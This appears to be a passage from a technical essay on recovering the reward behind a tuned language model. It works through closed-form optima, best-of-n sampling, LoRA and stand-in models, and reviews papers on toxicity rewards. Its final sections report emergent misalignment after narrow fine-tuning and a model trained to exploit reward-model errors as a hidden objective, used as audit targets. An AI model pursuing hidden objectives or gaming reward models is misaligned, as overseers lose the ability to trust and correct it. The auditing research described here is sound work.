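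This lets an investigator test candidate rewards without any tuning. For many pairs of replies to the same prompt, the investigator plots the difference in log-probability ratio against the difference in a candidate's reward. The right candidate gives a straight line through the origin with slope $1/\beta$. The test requires the reply probabilities from both models, which outsiders often cannot get for a commercial system.

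### The wrong starting model, and several stages

If the investigator uses the wrong starting model, $\pi_0'$ instead of $\pi_0$, the inferred reward is off by $\beta\log(\pi_0/\pi_0')$, so tendencies that the true starting model already had look like effects of the reward. In the essay example, if the substitute model gives praise a probability of 0.5 and criticism 0.4, the inferred advantage of praise falls from 1 to 0.54.

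Large models often go through several rounds of tuning. If a first round uses reward $r_1$ with penalty $\beta_1$, and a second starts from the result and uses $r_2$ and $\beta_2$, then at the optimum of both,

$$\log\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}=\frac{r_1(x,y)}{\beta_1}+\frac{r_2(x,y)}{\beta_2}+c(x).$$

The two rewards appear only as a sum. To separate them, the investigator needs the model from between the rounds. Swapping the rounds would not change this sum, but order did affect the maze agents' preferences in some cases. This is one sign that real training departs from the formula. If the second penalty instead measures distance from the original starting model, full optimisation erases the effect of the first round.

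### When tuning falls short of the optimum

Real tuning only approximates the optimum. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) proves that the shortfall in the objective is exactly

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi^*).$$

A small shortfall in $J$ can still distort the inferred reward. Suppose the essay model's tuning stops early, with probabilities of 0.55 for praise, 0.40 for criticism and 0.05 for refusal. Tuning has achieved three quarters of the possible improvement in $J$, but the formula gives praise an advantage of 0.51 over criticism instead of 1, and criticism an advantage of 0.14 over refusal instead of 0.5. The investigator would rank the three responses correctly but get the ratio between the two advantages wrong.

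The formula doesn't apply to the objectives some developers use. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) lists several recent projects that improved performance by tuning with $\beta=0$. The optimum then puts all its probability on the highest-reward replies, so any remaining variety comes from the algorithm and from stopping early. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) describes a penalty that reverses the order of the two policies in the KL divergence, which leads to a different solution.

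Models that use tools need another correction. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) shows that in such tasks the total reward equals the sum of

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid s_t)}+V^*(s_t)-\mathbb{E}[V^*(s_{t+1})]$$

over the steps, where $V^*$ is the best expected return from a state. In plain text generation, each token fully determines the next state, so the values cancel between steps and only a term for the prompt remains. If a web search may or may not find the answer, the values no longer cancel, and the log-probability ratio alone does not give the reward.

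The choice of algorithm matters too. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) introduces an algorithm that optimises the usual objective about as well as PPO, but language-model judges often preferred replies from the models trained with it.

In all these cases, the investigator has to tune comparison models, because the outcome depends on how the training program works. Tuning is also the only way to learn how a reward affects replies to prompts outside the training set, because the formula treats each prompt separately, while a network shares its weights across all prompts. On a new prompt, the log-probability ratio describes how tuning changed the model's behaviour, which may not match what the training reward would have favoured.

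### Recovering a reward for non-toxic text

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, applied IRL to two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They tuned each with PPO to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then trained a linear layer on the frozen network to score the tuned model's text above the starting model's. The recovered rewards separated toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger.

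These figures are less impressive because each training pair matched a non-toxic text from the tuned model with a toxic one from the starting model. A scorer trained on such pairs would learn to penalise toxicity even if the tuning had been for something else, such as shorter replies. A good control would be to repeat the procedure on a model not tuned against toxicity.

Joselowitz and colleagues also retrained the starting models on the recovered rewards, with 15 seeds. The table gives the probability of toxic output on a standard set of prompts. The "poor" rewards came from models whose tuning had gone badly.

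| Model | Pythia-70M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| Tuned on the original reward | 6.7 ± 0.4% | 22.2 ± 1.2% |
| Retrained on a good recovered reward | 6.2 ± 1.0% | 22.3 ± 0.6% |
| Retrained on a poor recovered reward | 16.5 ± 3.2% | 23.6 ± 0.5% |

For the smaller model, a good recovered reward had about the same effect as the original, though the results varied more between seeds. The larger model is a weak test, because even the original reward lowered toxicity by only 1.5 percentage points.

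Joselowitz and colleagues saved a recovered reward after each of 60 rounds of training on the smaller model. Eight of these rewards classified toxicity about equally well, but some mainly penalised toxic text while others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. The researchers see this variety as useful because a developer can choose the reward that suits a task. It also creates uncertainty about what a particular model learned, which someone who recovers only one reward would not see.

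### Posterior distributions over rewards

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, members of the same research group, inferred a probability distribution over rewards. They tuned models of up to 8 billion parameters against toxicity, and tested helpfulness as well. For each prompt, they took one reply from the tuned model and one from the starting model. The reward was a weighted sum of features from a frozen network, and the probability of preferring the tuned model's reply $a$ to the other reply $b$ was

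$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(R(a)-R(b))}}.$$

Bou and colleagues treat this as a model of preferences, but it also follows from the closed form. If one reply is drawn from each model and the two are shuffled, the probability that $a$ came from the tuned model is exactly this expression, with $\alpha=1/\beta$.

The inferred reward scored the tuned model's reply higher in 75 per cent of pairs for a 1-billion-parameter model and 77 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter model. This may be close to the best possible. In the essay example, even someone who knew the true reward would pick the tuned model's reply only 75 per cent of the time, because the two models being compared often write the same kind of reply.

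Bou and colleagues updated the posterior over five rounds of data, and it became far narrower than in a single-round analysis. Pairwise accuracy did not improve (75.2 per cent, against 76.0), although the inferred reward separated toxic from non-toxic texts better. The method considers only rewards that are weighted sums of the chosen features, a restriction the paper acknowledges. The posterior could also narrow if the true reward were not one of these.

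As a stronger check, the researchers retrained a 1-billion-parameter model on the inferred rewards. With the average reward from the first round, the model avoided toxic words by writing meaningless fragments. With the rewards from rounds two to five, it reduced toxicity about as much as a model tuned on the real classifier, over five runs. When the researchers planted irrelevant keywords in some prompts, the posterior variance of the inferred reward identified the affected replies with an AUC (the chance of ranking an affected reply above an unaffected one) of about 0.87, compared with 0.56 for a toxicity score.

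In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) require a larger reward gap between the two replies in pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. They prove that these requirements leave fewer possible rewards, but the true reward may be among those removed. For example, if both models give equally polite replies to a prompt, the true reward scores them equally, so requiring a gap rules it out. Patel and colleagues nevertheless report that retraining with their rewards reduced toxicity more than retraining with rewards from standard IRL, and nearly as much as retraining with the true reward.

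### Retraining on rewards recovered from samples

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, ran the most informative of these experiments for the method, because they compared retrained models directly with the target. They tuned Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on each of five known reward models. Their method then needs only samples. It mixes one reply from the tuned model with four from the starting model and trains a network to find the odd one out, choosing reply $i$ with probability

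$$\frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{R(x,y_j)}}.$$

The starting model's probabilities and $Z(x)$ cancel, so the network learns $r/\beta$ up to a term for the prompt.

The rank correlation between each recovered reward and its own true reward was between 0.81 and 0.89. To choose between the five reward models, an investigator would also need each recovered reward's correlations with the other four. Reward models trained on human preferences tend to score clear, relevant replies highly, so a recovered reward might correlate at 0.8 with the wrong reward model.

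Beigi and colleagues then tuned the starting model on each recovered reward with the original PPO settings. They separately compared this approach, as shown in the table, with two other ways of copying the target: imitating its replies, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which treats the target's replies as preferred to the starting model's.

| Model | KL divergence from target | True reward | Win rate against target |
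|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.046 | 2.15 | 18% |
| Imitation | 0.044 | 3.78 | 39% |
| Retrained on recovered reward | 0.024 | 4.41 | 48% |
| DPO | 0.018 | 4.52 | 50% |
| Target | 0 | 4.55 | 50% |

Retraining on the recovered reward closed 94 per cent of the gap in true reward but removed only about half the KL divergence. Imitation closed two thirds of the reward gap and removed almost none of the divergence. Matching the target's score is therefore much easier than matching its behaviour. Some of the 0.024 divergence left after retraining may be ordinary variation between tuning runs. Tuning several models on the true reward with different seeds would show how much divergence to expect from that variation alone.

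### Best of n, adapters and smaller models

An investigator who cannot tune full-size comparison models can use sampling to imitate tuning on a candidate reward. **Best-of-n sampling** draws $n$ replies from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest reward. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves, for a simplified language model, that best-of-n approaches the KL-penalised optimum as replies get longer, if $n$ grows exponentially with their length. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) extends the theory to models in which each token depends on earlier ones. In the worked examples of *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024), best-of-n achieves nearly the highest possible win rate over the starting model for a given KL divergence.

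In the essay example, the best of four replies is praise 76 per cent of the time, close to the tuned model's 78. But best-of-four chooses a refusal only if all four replies are refusals, which happens once in 10,000 times, while the tuned model refuses 1.3 per cent of the time. If the reward for praise were 0.1 instead of 1, best-of-four would still choose praise 76 per cent of the time, but a model tuned with $\beta=0.5$ would praise only 37 per cent of the time. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of replies, so it can't distinguish two candidate rewards that rank replies the same way.

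*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows that a reward model that ranks every reply correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but can do worse in RLHF than a less accurate one. Best-of-n therefore doesn't reveal whether a candidate reward is hard to learn from.

Best-of-$n$ sampling cannot move far from the starting model. Its KL divergence from that model is at most $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or about 1.8 for $n=16$. Reaching a divergence of 10 would take about 60,000 samples per prompt.

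**Low-rank adapters** (LoRA) reduce the computing resources needed for tuning. The training program freezes the model's weights and trains pairs of small matrices, whose products it adds to some of the weight matrices. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) reviews evidence that LoRA performs about as well as full tuning in reinforcement learning, even with very small matrices. In *SRPO* (2026), an adapter reached 97.8 per cent of full tuning's accuracy on a mathematics test with 1.3 per cent of the trainable parameters and about a third of the memory. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites more careful comparisons, run with 10 to 20 random seeds, in which LoRA trailed full tuning by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points on the larger tasks.

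These are test scores, though, and two models can get the same score while behaving differently. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that in reinforcement learning, LoRA moved the weights about a seventh as far as full fine-tuning did and left the input and output layers unchanged. *Donors and Recipients* (2025) compared the two methods across many combinations of task and language. Their score changes correlated at about 0.83 but had the same sign only about two thirds of the time. LoRA should therefore be more reliable for a reward's main effect than for its side effects. If the target's developers used adapters, LoRA comparison models match the pipeline better than fully fine-tuned ones would.

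Using **smaller models** saves more compute. In *Proxy OPD* (2026), researchers tuned models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, then transferred the resulting changes to an 8-billion-parameter model, which improved on every benchmark. The 4-billion model was the better source for mathematics and following instructions, and the 1.7-billion model for programming, so the model closest in size is not always the best stand-in. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) argues that no number of small-model experiments can establish whether their results hold at a larger scale. It cites one project that accurately predicted a 67-billion-parameter model's performance from runs with a thousandth of the compute, and another in which small models stopped being a reliable guide once other training settings changed.

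None of these papers tested whether a stand-in can be used to identify the reward behind a fully tuned model. An investigator with the budget for a few full runs could use the first ones to check this. They would tune both the full-size model and the stand-in on two candidate rewards and see whether the same behaviours distinguish the candidates in both. If so, they can use the stand-in to narrow down the list of candidates before doing further full runs on the most likely ones.

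### Broad effects of narrow tuning

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. In the best-known example, emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model give harmful or hostile answers to many other questions. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), researchers fine-tuned one model on medicine, one on finance and one on sports, then asked each model 168 questions from outside its subject, eight times per question. The models gave misaligned answers 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of the time, respectively.

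An investigator could not tell the medical model from the sports model by these rates. Questions about medicine and sport would probably separate them easily, so probes meant to infer the training data or reward should include the subjects on the candidate list. Probes meant to infer what the model pursues now should also cover other subjects, because a reward for "bad medical advice" would not explain hostile answers about history. The finance model has a noticeably higher rate than the others, but with one model per subject, the random seed might account for part of the difference.

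*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect to be brittle. At first, a few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately. When the researchers evened out a superficial difference in the data without changing its meaning, this quick recovery disappeared, and models repeatedly became misaligned and then realigned. A comparison model trained on data with the right content but the wrong surface details could therefore behave differently from the target, and the investigator might reject the correct candidate.

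The training schedule seems to matter less. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow data set, looking for runs that learned it equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere, and found no strong examples. However, they could use the model's activations before tuning to predict the alignment scores of individual answers after tuning. Part of the broad effect depends on what the model had already learned, which is another reason to start comparison models from the target's own starting model.

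These experiments used supervised fine-tuning on example answers, so the size of the effects may differ under reinforcement learning.

### Hidden objectives as test cases

In the toxicity and reward-model experiments, the same researchers chose the rewards and inferred them, so the tests were not blind. Marks and colleagues reported a blind test in their 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They taught a language model about systematic errors in reward models, then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited others that training had never reinforced. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three identified the objective. They used methods such as searching the training data, prompting the model in unusual ways and examining its internal features, and did not need to train comparison models on candidate rewards.

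A model like this would be a hard but useful target for the candidate-reward method. An investigator might write a separate reward for each odd habit, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Comparison models tuned on these rewards would reproduce the listed habits but probably not the others, because they would not have read about the remaining errors. The better candidate is "do whatever reward models score highly". Testing it requires copying both the stage in which the model learned about the errors and the reinforcement learning. The habits that training never reinforced are the best tests, because they distinguish this general objective from a collection of individual habits.

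An easier test could use Beigi and colleagues' five reward models. One team would tune four models on each reward with different seeds and give the 20 unlabeled models to a second team. For each model, the second team would assign probabilities to the five rewards, using the log-probability ratio, best-of-n sampling and LoRA comparison models separately. Scoring the three methods with the log score proposed for the gridworld test would show which is most accurate, and whether tuning comparison models improves on the log-probability ratio by enough to justify the extra compute.
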